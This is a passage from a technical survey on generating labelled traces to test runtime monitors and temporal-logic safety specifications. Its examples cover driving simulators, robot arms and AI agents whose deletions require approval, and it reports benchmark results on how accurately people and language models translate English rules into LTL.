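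They measured coverage in three ways. The finest criterion counts how many of the 15 physically possible cases occurred in at least one run. The second counts only cases in which exactly one condition changes, since a fault in handling one condition can be hidden when several change at once. The coarsest counts the formulas whose precondition was met at least once. The table gives two numbers where the two driving programs had different results.

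| Method | Possible cases (of 15) | Single-change cases (of 13) | Preconditions met at least once (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| random, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| random, same number of vehicles | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| ScenicNL | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

STADA exceeded the best baseline's final coverage after 10 to 12 runs. Saha and colleagues don't report what share of the individual runs met their precondition, so a tester can't tell from these results how many simulations it takes to get one useful trace. Only 14 of the 20 graphs for the original rules are physically possible, so 24 of the 80 runs targeted cases that can't occur.

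No method met the preconditions of two rules. One precondition requires two cars to be away from an intersection at one step and both at it in the next. The simulator ran at 20 steps per second, so both cars would have had to arrive within the same 0.05 seconds. When the researchers replaced "next" with "eventually", STADA met the precondition with both driving programs, after 3 steps with one and 8 with the other. A rule that uses "next" depends on the recording rate, and this dependence matters much more for a car than for an assistant whose steps are tool calls.

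The other rule covers overtaking in the oncoming lane. STADA generated routes through that lane, but the driving programs had never learned this manoeuvre and stayed behind the other car. Every run of these two programs satisfied the rule vacuously.

Even when the precondition is met, the tester can't choose whether the trace satisfies or violates the specification. A careful driving program will produce only satisfying traces, however good the scenes are. A tester who needs violations to check a monitor would have to run a worse driving program in the same scenes.

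### Generating a crash and its avoidance together

Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the motion of every vehicle, including the one under test. They write their specifications in signal temporal logic, which has propositions about measured quantities and allows time limits in seconds. In one type of scenario, the car in front brakes hard. The program starts with an ordinary traffic scene and changes the front car's motion until the car behind would hit it by simply driving on. It then keeps that motion fixed and generates a response for the car behind, which may begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes observable.

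The order and the division of roles matter. When the requirements for either car could change the motion of both, the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to make the rear car safe was to move the front car out of its way.

A successful braking scene provides a violating and a satisfying trace for the rule "never collide". The rear car crashes in the first because it doesn't react, and avoids the crash in the second by reacting. The traces form a matched pair because they are identical until the reaction begins.

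The program also rejects a specification if the dangerous event already happens in the original scene, because the solver would then have nothing to add. After generation, a monitor accepts or rejects each scene. To test the monitor, the researchers wrote separate judging programs that share no code with the specification. Out of 400 attempts, the monitor accepted 204 scenes, and the judging programs confirmed 203 of them. The monitor also rejected 81 of the 284 scenes that the judging programs classed as valid. The same researchers wrote the specifications and the judging programs, so a misunderstanding about what makes a scene valid could have affected both.

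### Recording safe demonstrations with a robot arm

Peng and colleagues generate traces to both train and test robots. Their benchmark has 200 household tasks in six families. In the formulas below, "intact" means upright and not dropped. The last column gives the share of violations in 21,000 simulated test runs with seven robot control models.

| Family | Tasks | Safety rule | Runs with a violation |
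|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter: take an object from a crowded table | 55 | G (all objects intact); with liquids, also G ¬spilled | 0% |
| Cabinet: put an object into a drawer | 35 | G (object and obstacle intact) | 30% |
| Lid: cover a container, then move it | 30 | (container on table) W (lid on container), and G ¬dropped | 13% |
| Stack: take an object out of a stack | 28 | G (object and stack intact) | 42% |
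| Jar: close a jar, then move it | 26 | (jar on table) W (jar closed), and G (jar intact) | 44% |
| Dusty: clean a container, then pour food into it | 26 | G (food neither touched nor dropped) | 24% |

All of these are safety properties. The Lid and Jar rules use weak until, so an idle robot satisfies them.

The generator starts from a database of 1,547 grasps for 221 objects, which people marked by hand and the researchers tested in the simulator. Each family has a fixed sequence of motion segments. For Cabinet, the robot clears the way, opens the drawer, puts the object in and closes the drawer. A motion planner computes collision-free paths for movements through open space, while other segments are straight lines or retrace an earlier path. The generator randomly varies the grasp, the approach and the height of the lift, so no two demonstrations of a task are the same.

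Before a run, the program checks that the starting scene doesn't already break the rule, and rearranges the objects if it does. The simulator then executes the motion. At every step, a monitor labels each part of the rule as satisfied so far or violated. The program keeps the run only if the robot completed the task and the monitor found no violation. People can also steer the simulated arm by hand, and the same monitor labels those runs.

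The published set has 40 demonstrations for each task, 8,000 in total, with about 11.6 million frames. The average trace is about 1,450 frames long, which makes the set a good test of whether a monitor retains information about earlier events, such as the closing of the jar.

### Robots that seem safe because they do nothing

The researchers trained four robot control models on the demonstrations. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers also tested three of them without this training. The table shows the results of 600 runs per model with the original scene and instruction.

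| Model | No violation | Robot touched a task object | No violation, among runs with a touch | Task completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, untrained | 77.7% | 41.3% | 46.0% | 0.3% |
| π0.5, trained | 82.5% | 83.7% | 79.1% | 29.8% |
| π0, untrained | 83.3% | 56.3% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| π0, trained | 76.2% | 95.8% | 75.1% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, untrained | 83.2% | 33.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
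| SmolVLA, trained | 62.7% | 88.7% | 57.9% | 7.5% |
| GR00T N1.6, trained | 72.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% | 15.5% |

The untrained models completed almost no tasks, and in half to four fifths of their runs without a violation, the robot never touched a relevant object. They therefore look safer in the first column than most of the trained models. After training, SmolVLA breaks the rules more often overall because it does more, and its share of runs without a violation falls from 83.2% to 62.7%. Among runs in which the robot touched something, however, that share rises from 48.8% to 57.9%.

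The same effect can make a robot look safer when it has only become less capable. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the trained SmolVLA's violations fell from 37% of runs to 31%. But it also touched objects less often, and in runs where it did touch one, the violation rate stayed at 42%. The share of tasks it completed safely dropped from 7.5% to 0.5%.

Depending on the model, the trained robots broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of the runs in which they completed the task.

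Checking whether the robot touched an object is a coarse test for vacuity. In a Lid task, a robot may nudge the container but never try to lift it. That run counts as safe after a touch, although the order of covering and lifting was never tested. The replacement test described earlier would identify this run as vacuous, because the trace would still satisfy the rule if "lid on container" were replaced with "false".

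Huang and colleagues use a finer measure, the number of violations per event that triggers a rule, such as the start of a grasp. They reset the monitor once the robot has recovered from a violation, so one run can contribute several violations. They applied it to seven models. On 40 tabletop tasks, the models that succeeded more often had fewer violations per trigger. On 50 more complex kitchen tasks, the most capable models had the most violations per trigger, though with only five models this pattern wasn't statistically significant. Greater activity can't explain the kitchen result, because the measure already accounts for how much a robot does.

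### Which monitor faults can a set of safe traces reveal?

The 8,000 demonstrations contain no violations, because the generator discarded every run that had one. They can therefore reveal a monitor's false alarms but not the violations it misses. A monitor that always reports "no violation" would be correct on all of them.

The set is large enough to put a useful bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 8,000 independent traces, its false-alarm rate on traces of this kind is below about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence. The 40 demonstrations for each task share a scene and a sequence of motions, so they aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.

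The filter's mistakes are harder to notice. If its labelling function misses a spill, the run stays in the set with the label "safe", and a monitor that detects the spill will appear to raise a false alarm. The tester should check the recording before concluding that the monitor is wrong.

The simplest remedy is to keep the discarded runs, along with the step at which the monitor found the violation. The control models' test runs are another source, with 4,639 violations in 21,000 simulated runs. The untrained models and the trained SmolVLA mostly broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something. In the Stack tasks, the trained π0 and π0.5 typically broke one about a quarter of the way through the time left after first contact. A tester who needs late violations should therefore take more runs from the better models.

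The Clutter test runs contain no violations, although the robot touched an object in about 4,000 of them. The same checks for drops and tilts found more than 1,100 violations in Cabinet, so they work in principle. But the Clutter runs can't show whether a monitor would detect a toppled cup there. To find out, the tester has to topple one on purpose, for example by planning a path through the cup, and then check in the recording that it fell. For the Jar rule, it may be enough to swap two motion segments so that the robot lifts the jar before closing it. The tester still has to check the run, since the gripper may fail to lift the jar.

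## How can traces reveal a wrong specification?

A well-formed formula can fail to express the rule its author intended. A monitor built from it then enforces the wrong rule, even if the monitor has no faults.

Suppose the environment in the running example now has two files. Since (¬d) W a permits any number of deletions after one approval, it accepts the trace "a d d". The author may have wanted a fresh approval for each deletion, which takes a longer formula:

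((¬d) W a) ∧ G(d → N((¬d) W a))

N stands for weak next. The first part is the old rule, and the second part restarts it after every deletion. With X instead of N, even "a d" would violate the formula because no step follows the deletion.

### A trace on which two formulas disagree

To show the author the difference, a tester looks for a distinguishing trace, one that satisfies the first formula and not the second. As in the earlier path searches, each state of the combined automaton is a pair, with one state for each formula:

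| State | First formula | Stricter formula | On o, go to | On a, go to | On d, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval yet (start) | satisfied so far | satisfied so far | A | B | E |
| B: approval available | satisfied | satisfied so far | B | B | C |
| C: approval used up | satisfied | satisfied so far | C | B | D |
| D | satisfied | violated | D | D | D |
| E | violated | violated | E | E | E |

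D is the only accepting state because it is the only state where the first formula is true and the second is false. A path search from A reaches D by "a d d", which is the shortest trace that distinguishes the two formulas. No state makes the first formula false and the second true, so the second, stricter formula implies the first.

The author can judge this trace without reading either formula, by deciding whether an agent that gets one approval and then deletes two files has done something wrong. If it has, the first formula is too weak, and if it hasn't, the second is too strong. Random traces would reveal this difference much less often, because with two files, the formulas disagree on only 6 of the 72 executable four-step traces.

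The method needs a second formula, and an author who never thought about repeated deletions won't supply one. A tester can instead derive alternative formulas from mistakes people are known to make.

### Mistakes people make

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such mistakes in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), after two of the team attended a robot planning talk where nobody in the room noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to LTL. The team surveyed students in a university logic course over three years, along with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated short English rules into LTL, translated formulas into English, and decided whether given traces satisfied given formulas.

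Writing formulas was the hardest task. Students in the main survey got 47% of their formulas wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, students made errors 23% of the time and researchers 15%. A smaller group of 11 students, who explained their reasoning aloud, did about as badly as the other students.

The table applies three of the mistakes to the running example, with the shortest trace that exposes each.

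| Mistake | Intended formula | Formula written | Distinguishing trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaving out "always" | G(d → F a) | d → F a | o d |
| confusing until with weak until | (¬d) W a | (¬d) U a | o |
| assuming "eventually" picks the first occurrence | (¬d) U (d ∧ N G ¬d) | F(d ∧ N G ¬d) | d d |

The most common mistake was to leave out "always", which happened in 64 of 398 translations into LTL. Without it, d → F a applies only to the first step, so the unapproved deletion in "o d" goes unnoticed. Participants misunderstood "until" mainly when reading formulas. Half of the students in the main survey and 9 of the 11 in the smaller group made this mistake.

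The third mistake came from a rule that a red light is on in exactly one state. Seventeen participants, including two researchers in formal methods, wrote a formula that also lets the light come on several times. In the running example, the intended rule is "exactly one deletion", but on a finite trace the formula in the table means only "at least one deletion", because any trace with a deletion has a last deletion.

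A tester can make these changes to a formula automatically, compute a distinguishing trace for each, and show the traces to the formula's author. Greenman and colleagues didn't test this procedure. In the survey, eight answers said a formula makes a light blink forever, although a trace in which the light never comes on also satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues suggested that participants might have avoided this error if the survey had also asked for a satisfying and a violating trace.

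### Mistakes language models make

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a similar task, with 306 rules derived from *Little Tricky Logic* and 141 from textbooks. The prompts specified which proposition stood for which phrase. Averaged over all models and prompts, only 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. The best combination of model and prompt reached 72%, using a prompt that had the model build the formula as a Python data structure. The models often put a temporal operator in the wrong place or applied it to the wrong part of the formula.

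They also found that the reference implied the model's formula in 34% of cases, and the model's formula implied the reference in 32%. Subtracting the equivalent formulas leaves about 10% that were strictly too weak and 7% that were strictly too strong. A monitor misses violations if its formula is too weak and raises false alarms if it is too strong.

Newer models also make many mistakes. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas, each with four English versions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 63% to 67%, depending on whether the prompt included examples. Accuracy was lower for larger formulas. Many of the formulas are larger than typical safety rules, with up to 80 operators and propositions, so accuracy on short rules may be higher.

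Simple checks that need no reference formula catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator and used a program to test whether some trace satisfies each output formula and some trace violates it. About 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so more than half passed with the wrong meaning.

Bayat and colleagues use a program to translate the formula back into English by fixed rules, then have the user confirm it. This catches some errors, but the English can be as ambiguous as the original. Their program renders U as "until", which many people read as weak until. A user who reads "no deletion until an approval" may therefore accept (¬d) U a when (¬d) W a was meant. The trace "o" exposes the mistake because it violates the first formula but satisfies the second.

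### A benchmark with a good and a bad trace for every rule

VLTL-Bench, which English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, introduced, uses traces to score translations automatically. Each entry contains an English sentence, the correct formula, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The entries come from three scenarios:

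- In the warehouse, a robot searches for, picks up and delivers items from 80 types of object.
- In traffic control, an agent changes lights and photographs or records what happens on the street.
- In search and rescue, a robot brings aid, communicates with people and avoids threats. "Avoid" is an action here, although in English it often means "never", so a translator can easily mistake it for part of the rule's logic.

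The entries come from 43 templates, 36 from an earlier benchmark called nl2spec and 7 new ones. Each template combines a sentence pattern, a formula with placeholders, and patterns for the two traces. For example, with "always p or q", p or q must be true at every step of the good trace, and both must be false in at least one step of the bad trace.

To make an entry, the generator draws actions and objects from a scenario, picks a template and fills in the formula. It then writes the sentence with varied wording and puts the same actions into the trace patterns. GPT-4o removes sentences that make no sense. In one warehouse entry, the sentence has "long chair" and "glass for alcoholic beverage" where the formula has bench and wine_glass.

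The benchmark scores four tasks separately. Lifting finds the phrases that stand for propositions and replaces them with placeholders. Translation turns the resulting sentence into a formula, grounding matches each phrase to a proposition in the scenario, and verification tests the finished formula on the two traces. The table shows the main results. NL2TL is a translation system that uses a small language model trained for the task, and its verification results are for a grounding prompt with nine examples.

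| Measure | Search and rescue | Traffic control | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 7,304 | 7,319 | 7,457 |
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases, best model | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation: correct formulas with placeholders, NL2TL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding: entries with every phrase matched correctly, best result | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Verification: correct on the good trace, NL2TL | 75.0% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
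| Verification: correct on the bad trace, NL2TL | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| Verification: correct on both, NL2TL | 54.4% | 60.8% | 46.2% |

The model probably got perfect translation scores largely because there were only 43 templates, and it could learn them all in training. Bayat and colleagues gave the benchmark's 42 distinct formulas to general-purpose models without such training, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 29 right, or 32 with examples in the prompt.

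Grounding was much harder. The warehouse has thousands of possible propositions, and even a prompt that described the whole scenario gave a fully correct match in only 13% of entries. A grounding error affects a monitor in the same way as a faulty labelling function, because the formula then refers to the wrong events.

### Why two traces are not enough

Results on a single trace overstate a formula's accuracy, because a formula that is always true correctly accepts every good trace and one that is always false correctly rejects every bad trace. In all three scenarios, every NL2TL formula was right on at least one of its two traces, so only the share of formulas that were right on both is informative.

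English and colleagues argue that passing both traces can replace a comparison with the correct formula. But wrong formulas can pass both. In the running example, suppose the good trace is "a d" and the bad trace is "d". At least five formulas with different meanings pass, and it takes three more traces to separate them:

| Formula | a d | d | a d d | o o | o d a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬d) W a | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
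| fresh approval for each deletion | satisfied | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |
| (¬d) U a | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
| F a | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| ¬d (the first step is not a deletion) | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Many more formulas would pass. There are 120 traces of one to four steps, and LTLf can express any division of these into satisfying and violating traces. Fixing the verdicts on two traces leaves 2^118 possible divisions, about 3 × 10³⁵. Most correspond to rules nobody would write, but the five in the table are all plausible mistakes.

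The benchmark's results suggest that this happens in practice. In the warehouse scenario, the prompt with nine examples matched every phrase correctly in at most 8% of entries, yet 46% of NL2TL's formulas passed both traces with the same kind of prompt. The scoring may have rejected some matches over details that don't affect the formula, but many of the passing formulas probably contained a wrong proposition.

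### Checking equivalence exactly

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses automata instead of sample traces to compare formulas. The framework tests the safety of language models that control household robots. In its first stage, a model translates safety rules into LTL. A program then builds one automaton that accepts traces satisfying the reference formula but not the model's, and another that accepts traces satisfying the model's formula but not the reference. If neither accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, any trace that either automaton accepts is a distinguishing trace.

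This check covers all traces at once. For two finite-trace automata with m and n states, the shortest trace on which they disagree has at most mn − 1 steps, because a shortest path never visits the same pair of states twice. For the two deletion rules, the limit is 8 steps. Testing every trace of one to eight steps would require 9,840 checks, whereas the search visits only five pairs of states.

In the revised 2026 version of *SENTINEL*, GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula for 71% of the rules, Claude Opus 4.7 for 76%, and the older DeepSeek-V3.1 for 84.5%. The earlier GPT-5 was correct on 99% of the ordering rules, such as "if the oven is on, it must eventually be turned off", but on only 37% of the rules that forbid a state. Prohibitions with a condition, such as keeping paper away from a stove that is on, were harder than unconditional ones.

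An exact check can give the wrong answer if it makes wrong assumptions about which traces are possible. Zhan and colleagues use Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. An infinite trace has no last step, so next and weak next mean the same thing. Their check would therefore treat the stricter deletion rule as equivalent to its faulty version with X, although the two rules differ on the finite trace "a d". If sessions end, the tester should build the automata for finite traces.

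If the environment contains only one file, no executable trace distinguishes the two deletion rules, because the agent can't delete a second file. The equivalence check would still report a difference, so the tester has to add the environment model to the search to find only disagreements that can occur.

### When the intended rule is unclear

An equivalence check also depends on the reference formula being right. Four experts wrote *SENTINEL*'s general rules, one of which is that an unplugged appliance must be off until someone plugs it in again. The reference formula uses U, which requires that someone eventually plug the appliance in, so leaving it unplugged and off forever violates the formula. That seems safe. A model that used W, which drops this requirement, would arguably have captured the rule better, but the check would mark its formula wrong.

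VLTL-Bench has a similar problem. A search-and-rescue sentence begins with "If" and doesn't contain "always", but its reference formula begins with G, the operator for "always". Most people would probably read the sentence as a standing rule, but a translator who applied it only to the first step would fail because of a convention the sentence doesn't state.

Some apparent translation errors are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Greenman and colleagues found 18 such answers in their main student survey. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off, but the intended meaning was only that it would be on at some point. After rewording the questions, Greenman and colleagues found only one such answer in their survey of researchers. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the English sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote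 29% of all their paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points.

A distinguishing trace can reveal such an ambiguity, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be. Consider "a a d d", two approvals followed by two deletions. The stricter formula rejects it because no approval comes between the deletions. An author who wanted one approval per file might accept it if the approvals were for different files, but not if they were for the same file. The letters don't show which happened, so the author can't decide whether to accept the trace. The tester then needs separate propositions for each file.

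People may judge even a detailed trace differently. An inbox's owner may think that one "yes" covers a whole batch of emails, while the company's security team wants a confirmation for each. Both can fully understand the trace and the formulas and still disagree, and neither an automaton nor more examples can determine whose rule the agent should follow.

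## How do labelled traces test a runtime monitor?

A tester feeds the monitor a labelled trace one step at a time and compares each verdict with the label for that step. After the last step, the tester signals that the session has ended and compares the final verdict too. The tester then resets the monitor and starts the next trace.

The comparison can reveal four kinds of error:

- A miss: the agent breaks the rule, but the monitor never raises an alarm.
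- A false alarm: the monitor raises an alarm although the agent has kept the rule.
- A late alarm: the monitor raises the alarm only some steps after the violation.
- A premature verdict: the monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated" while the correct verdict is still "undecided".

The table shows how a faulty monitor for the running rule, "no deletion before an approval", might do on eight traces.

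| Trace | First violation | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o d a o | step 2 | step 2 | correct alarm |
| o o d o | step 3 | step 3 | correct alarm |
| d o o o | step 1 | step 4 | late alarm |
| o o o d | step 4 | none | miss |
| a o d d | none | step 4 | false alarm |
| a d d o | none | step 3 | false alarm |
| o a d o | none | none | correct |
| o o o o | none | none | correct |

Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of violating traces on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The detection delay is the number of steps from the violation to the alarm. For the three violations the monitor caught, the delays are 0, 0 and 3, an average of 1. This average leaves out misses, so a monitor that missed "d o o o" would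 have a better average delay.

None of these measures shows whether a verdict was premature. Suppose this monitor reports "satisfied" after three o's in a row, which causes the miss on "o o o d". It also reports too early on "o o o o", but that verdict counts as correct because no deletion follows.

Precision and F1 also depend on how many violating traces the tester includes. Half of the traces in the table violate the rule. If only 10 of 1,000 sessions did, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 7 or 8 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so its precision would be about 1.5%. It is therefore better to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

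A monitor automaton for a fixed formula should make no errors, so even one disagreement with a correct label is a fault to fix, however high the F1 score. Scores are more useful when the monitor relies partly on a language model, because some errors are unavoidable.

### A fault that random sampling often misses

A tester can check the test set by seeding a fault, which means putting a known mistake into a copy of the monitor and seeing whether any trace exposes it. For example, the tester could build the copy from (¬d) U a instead of (¬d) W a, so that it requires an approval even if the agent deletes nothing.

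If the tester compares only final verdicts, "o o o o" is the only four-step trace that exposes this fault. The other 40 satisfying traces contain an approval before any deletion, so both versions accept them, and both versions reject every violating trace. If the tester draws 50 satisfying traces uniformly at random, with replacement, the chance of missing "o o o o" is (40/41)^50, or about 29%. Reducing it to 5% takes 122 draws.

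Running all 41 traces would be simpler, but the number of traces grows quickly with length. There are 29,525 satisfying ten-step traces and only one exposes the fault, so a random sample of 50 would miss it 99.8% of the time. A path search for a trace on which the two formulas give different verdicts finds "o" immediately, or "o o o o" if the trace must have four steps. A suite chosen to distinguish weak until from strong until therefore always includes a trace that exposes the fault.

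Comparing verdicts at every step also helps if the monitor gives four verdicts instead of three, because the correct and faulty monitors then already differ after the first step of any trace that starts with an o. Fourteen of the 41 satisfying traces start with an o, so the chance that 50 draws include none of them is less than one in a billion.

Other seeded faults need other traces. The table counts the four-step traces on which the final verdict is wrong:

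| Seeded fault | Formula | Satisfying traces that expose it (of 41) | Violating traces that expose it (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always demands an approval | (¬d) U a | 1 | 0 |
| ignores approvals | G ¬d | 25 | 0 |
| checks only the first step | ¬d | 0 | 13 |
| ignores the order | F a | 1 | 25 |

A test set needs both satisfying and violating traces, because violating traces alone can't expose the first two faults and satisfying traces alone can't expose the third.

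### Benchmark generators for monitors

*Timescales* is one of several programs that generate tests for runtime monitors. *RyBench* (Dündar and Ulus, 2026) reports that it produces traces for ten rules with time limits, at about a million events per second. Each trace satisfies its formula at every time point, according to the ecosyste.ms page for *timescales*. Like the safe robot demonstrations, these traces can therefore reveal false alarms but not missed violations.

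A generator by Krstić and Schneider produces satisfying and violating traces, but only for one type of formula, which combines data from several events. It also includes an oracle that computes the expected verdicts and a replayer that sends a stored trace to the monitor at a chosen speed.

*MLTL benchmark generation via formula progression* covers all of MLTL, a logic in which every temporal operator has a limit in steps, such as "an approval within the next five steps". A benchmark consists of a formula, input traces, and an oracle's verdict for each step. The algorithm rewrites the formula after each step and uses a solver to find steps that extend the trace. Three generation patterns control where the "false" verdicts fall. A later open-source tool, FPROGG, implements this approach.

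Each of these step labels describes the part of the trace that starts at that step, while a monitor's verdict describes the part that ends there. For the rule "an approval happens at some point" and the trace "o a o", where "a" is an approval, the step labels are "true, true, false", since no approval occurs from the third step on. A three-valued monitor correctly reports "undecided, satisfied, satisfied". A tester who compared the two lists directly would wrongly report errors in the monitor.

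Dündar and Ulus built RyBench to measure the speed of runtime monitors. It takes the place of a robot or vehicle and sends events to the monitor over the kind of messaging network those systems use. It can send random values or replay a recording. The random values have no temporal meaning, so they mainly test whether the monitor can read messages and keep up. Dündar and Ulus plan to generate events from a formula, with the correct verdicts attached, but RyBench does not do this yet.

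RyBench measures the time between sending an event and receiving the verdict. At 100,000 events per second, the median for the Reelay monitor was under a microsecond through shared memory and about 17 to 25 microseconds through the same computer's network software. For MonPoly, which runs as a separate program, the median was about 5 to 6 microseconds through shared memory and 18 to 24 through the network software. In some of MonPoly's network tests, the slowest 1% of verdicts took more than a millisecond. A language-model agent usually takes far longer than that to choose its next call, so for such an agent a delay of one step matters much more than these times.

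### When the label and the monitor share a mistake

If the tester computes the labels with the same code that the monitor runs, agreement between the labels and the monitor's output proves little. For example, if both use an automaton built from (¬d) U a, the label for "o o o o" is "violated", the monitor reports "violated", and the test passes. Such a test can still catch faults outside the shared code, such as a step the monitor skips, but not a mistake in the automaton.

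*End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) uses a language model to translate English rules into temporal logic and then write the monitors. Some of the prompts have the model validate its own outputs. This can catch slips, but a model that wrongly takes "until" to mean strong until may make the same mistake when it checks the result.

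One remedy is to write a second evaluator that works differently from the monitor. For the running rule, it can find the first deletion in the trace and check whether an approval comes before it. This requires no automaton or formula rewriting, so the evaluator is unlikely to share a programming error with the monitor. The 120 traces of one to four steps give 426 verdicts to compare.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) reports a check of this kind on a rule for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may apply a fix only if someone approved it at most six steps earlier and a checkpoint was completed at most three steps earlier. It must not send a report that contains secrets. Ferrando compared the Reelay monitor with an independent Python program on all 1,554 traces of one to four steps built from six kinds of event. All 5,910 verdicts matched.

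Four steps are too few for an approval to expire, so these traces would not expose a monitor that accepted approvals of any age. Ferrando therefore added 35 cases with approvals one to eight steps old and checkpoints one to five steps old. The monitor allowed the fix in exactly the right cases. Any rule with a time limit needs tests on both sides of the limit.

Two programmers who write their code independently could easily misread the rule in the same way. The survey by Greenman and colleagues showed that misreadings of "until", for example, are common. The second programmer should at least start from the English rule instead of the first programmer's formula.

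### Monitors with a machine-checked proof

Another remedy is to compute the labels with a monitor that has been proved correct in a proof assistant. Schneider, Basin and colleagues describe one in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, with a proof that its outputs agree with the definition of the logic. The logic supports time limits, and its variables let a formula match an approval to a particular file. The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines. The verified monitor processes roughly 4,000 events per second on a nontrivial formula, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly's original algorithm, but computing labels doesn't require a fast monitor.

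Researchers used a verified monitor to test two established monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, on random formulas and traces. For each combination of formula size and number of variables, they generated 1,000 formulas, each with four traces of 20 to 100 steps. They found two errors in MonPoly: it reported an extra violation past the end of the trace, and a heavily optimised part of its code gave wrong results for one pattern of formula. DejaVu differed from the standard semantics in three ways, all for formulas with equalities. A later verified monitor, presented in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, exposed further bugs in MonPoly.

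The proof covers the algorithm but not the code that reads formulas and logs. Schneider and colleagues took that code from MonPoly, so if it misread a formula, both monitors would check the same wrong formula, and comparing their outputs could not reveal the error.

Proofs on paper can contain errors that a proof assistant would catch. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a proof assistant to check the theorems behind the MLTL benchmark algorithm. Two of the three main theorems and a corollary were false as stated because they failed for some short traces.

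For example, the trace "o o" satisfies the rule "no deletion in the first three steps" under the definition of MLTL, because it contains no deletion. But after two rewriting steps, the remaining formula is "no deletion in the next step", which is not equivalent to "true". According to the original theorem, a trace satisfies a formula exactly when rewriting turns the formula into something equivalent to "true". The corrected version requires the trace to be long enough to settle the formula, in this case three steps. The original proof took 6 lines, and the checked one took about 1,000.

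Kosaian and colleagues found errors in the theorems. A generator that relied on the original theorem could therefore mislabel traces that end early, although the researchers did not find wrong labels in an existing benchmark. *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic Formula Progression* (Kosaian, Wang and Sloan, 2025) provides the verified algorithm as executable code, which a generator could use to compute its labels.

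### Cases checked by hand

A proof can't show that the formula expresses the intended rule, so a person should also label a few traces without looking at the formula or running any program. For the running rule, five are enough to settle the main decisions:

| Trace | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| the empty trace | whether an agent that does nothing keeps the rule |
| o | whether the rule demands an approval when nothing is deleted |
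| a d | whether an earlier approval permits a deletion |
| d a | whether a later approval can excuse a deletion |
| a d d | whether one approval permits several deletions |

These traces reveal mistakes shared by the formula, the monitor and the label generator, which even a million generated traces might miss. They won't reveal that a monitor loses its record of an approval after ten steps.

### TRAC: a monitor that uses a language model as its labeller

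In the tests so far, the monitor receives correct letters. When an agent writes free text, the system must first decide whether a sentence counts as an approval. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a method called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which uses a language model to make this decision and a program to check the order of events.

TRAC checks the rules by formula progression and reports "violated" or "satisfied" only once the remaining formula is literally "false" or "true". It also records each step that changed the formula, so a user can see what led to the verdict.

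Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling is perfect, meaning that the labelling function assigns every relevant proposition and no wrong ones. When TRAC then reports "violated", no continuation can satisfy the rule, and when it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. Perfect labels rule out false alarms but not misses or late alarms, because TRAC runs no satisfiability check. It can report "undecided" even when no continuation can satisfy what remains of the rule, as with F d ∧ G ¬d. The researchers cite earlier work that describes such formulas as rare in practice.

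The three verdicts cause a more common limitation. One of the researchers' examples is the rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. TRAC can never report a violation of this rule, or of the rule about searches and citations, so a tester who audits finished sessions also needs a final verdict.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the labeller makes mistakes. In the running example, if the labeller misses the approval in "a d", TRAC raises a false alarm. If it mistakes a harmless first step for an approval, TRAC reports "satisfied" and misses every later violation.

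### The reset and a false alarm on a correct trace

For this reason, and to count repeated violations, the researchers use a variant called TRAC_R. The published algorithm restores the original formula after every final verdict, whether "satisfied" or "violated". This produces a false alarm for (¬d) W a on the trace "a d". The approval turns the formula into "true", so TRAC_R reports "satisfied" and restores the formula, and the deletion then counts as a violation. The monitor therefore raises an alarm for every deletion, even an approved one.

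Resetting only after violations solves the problem for this rule, but not for every rule. Ferrando warns that resetting after each rejection can remove history that the rule still needs. In Ferrando's example, the monitor may reject a fix because the checkpoint is too old, and a reset would also discard an approval that is still valid.

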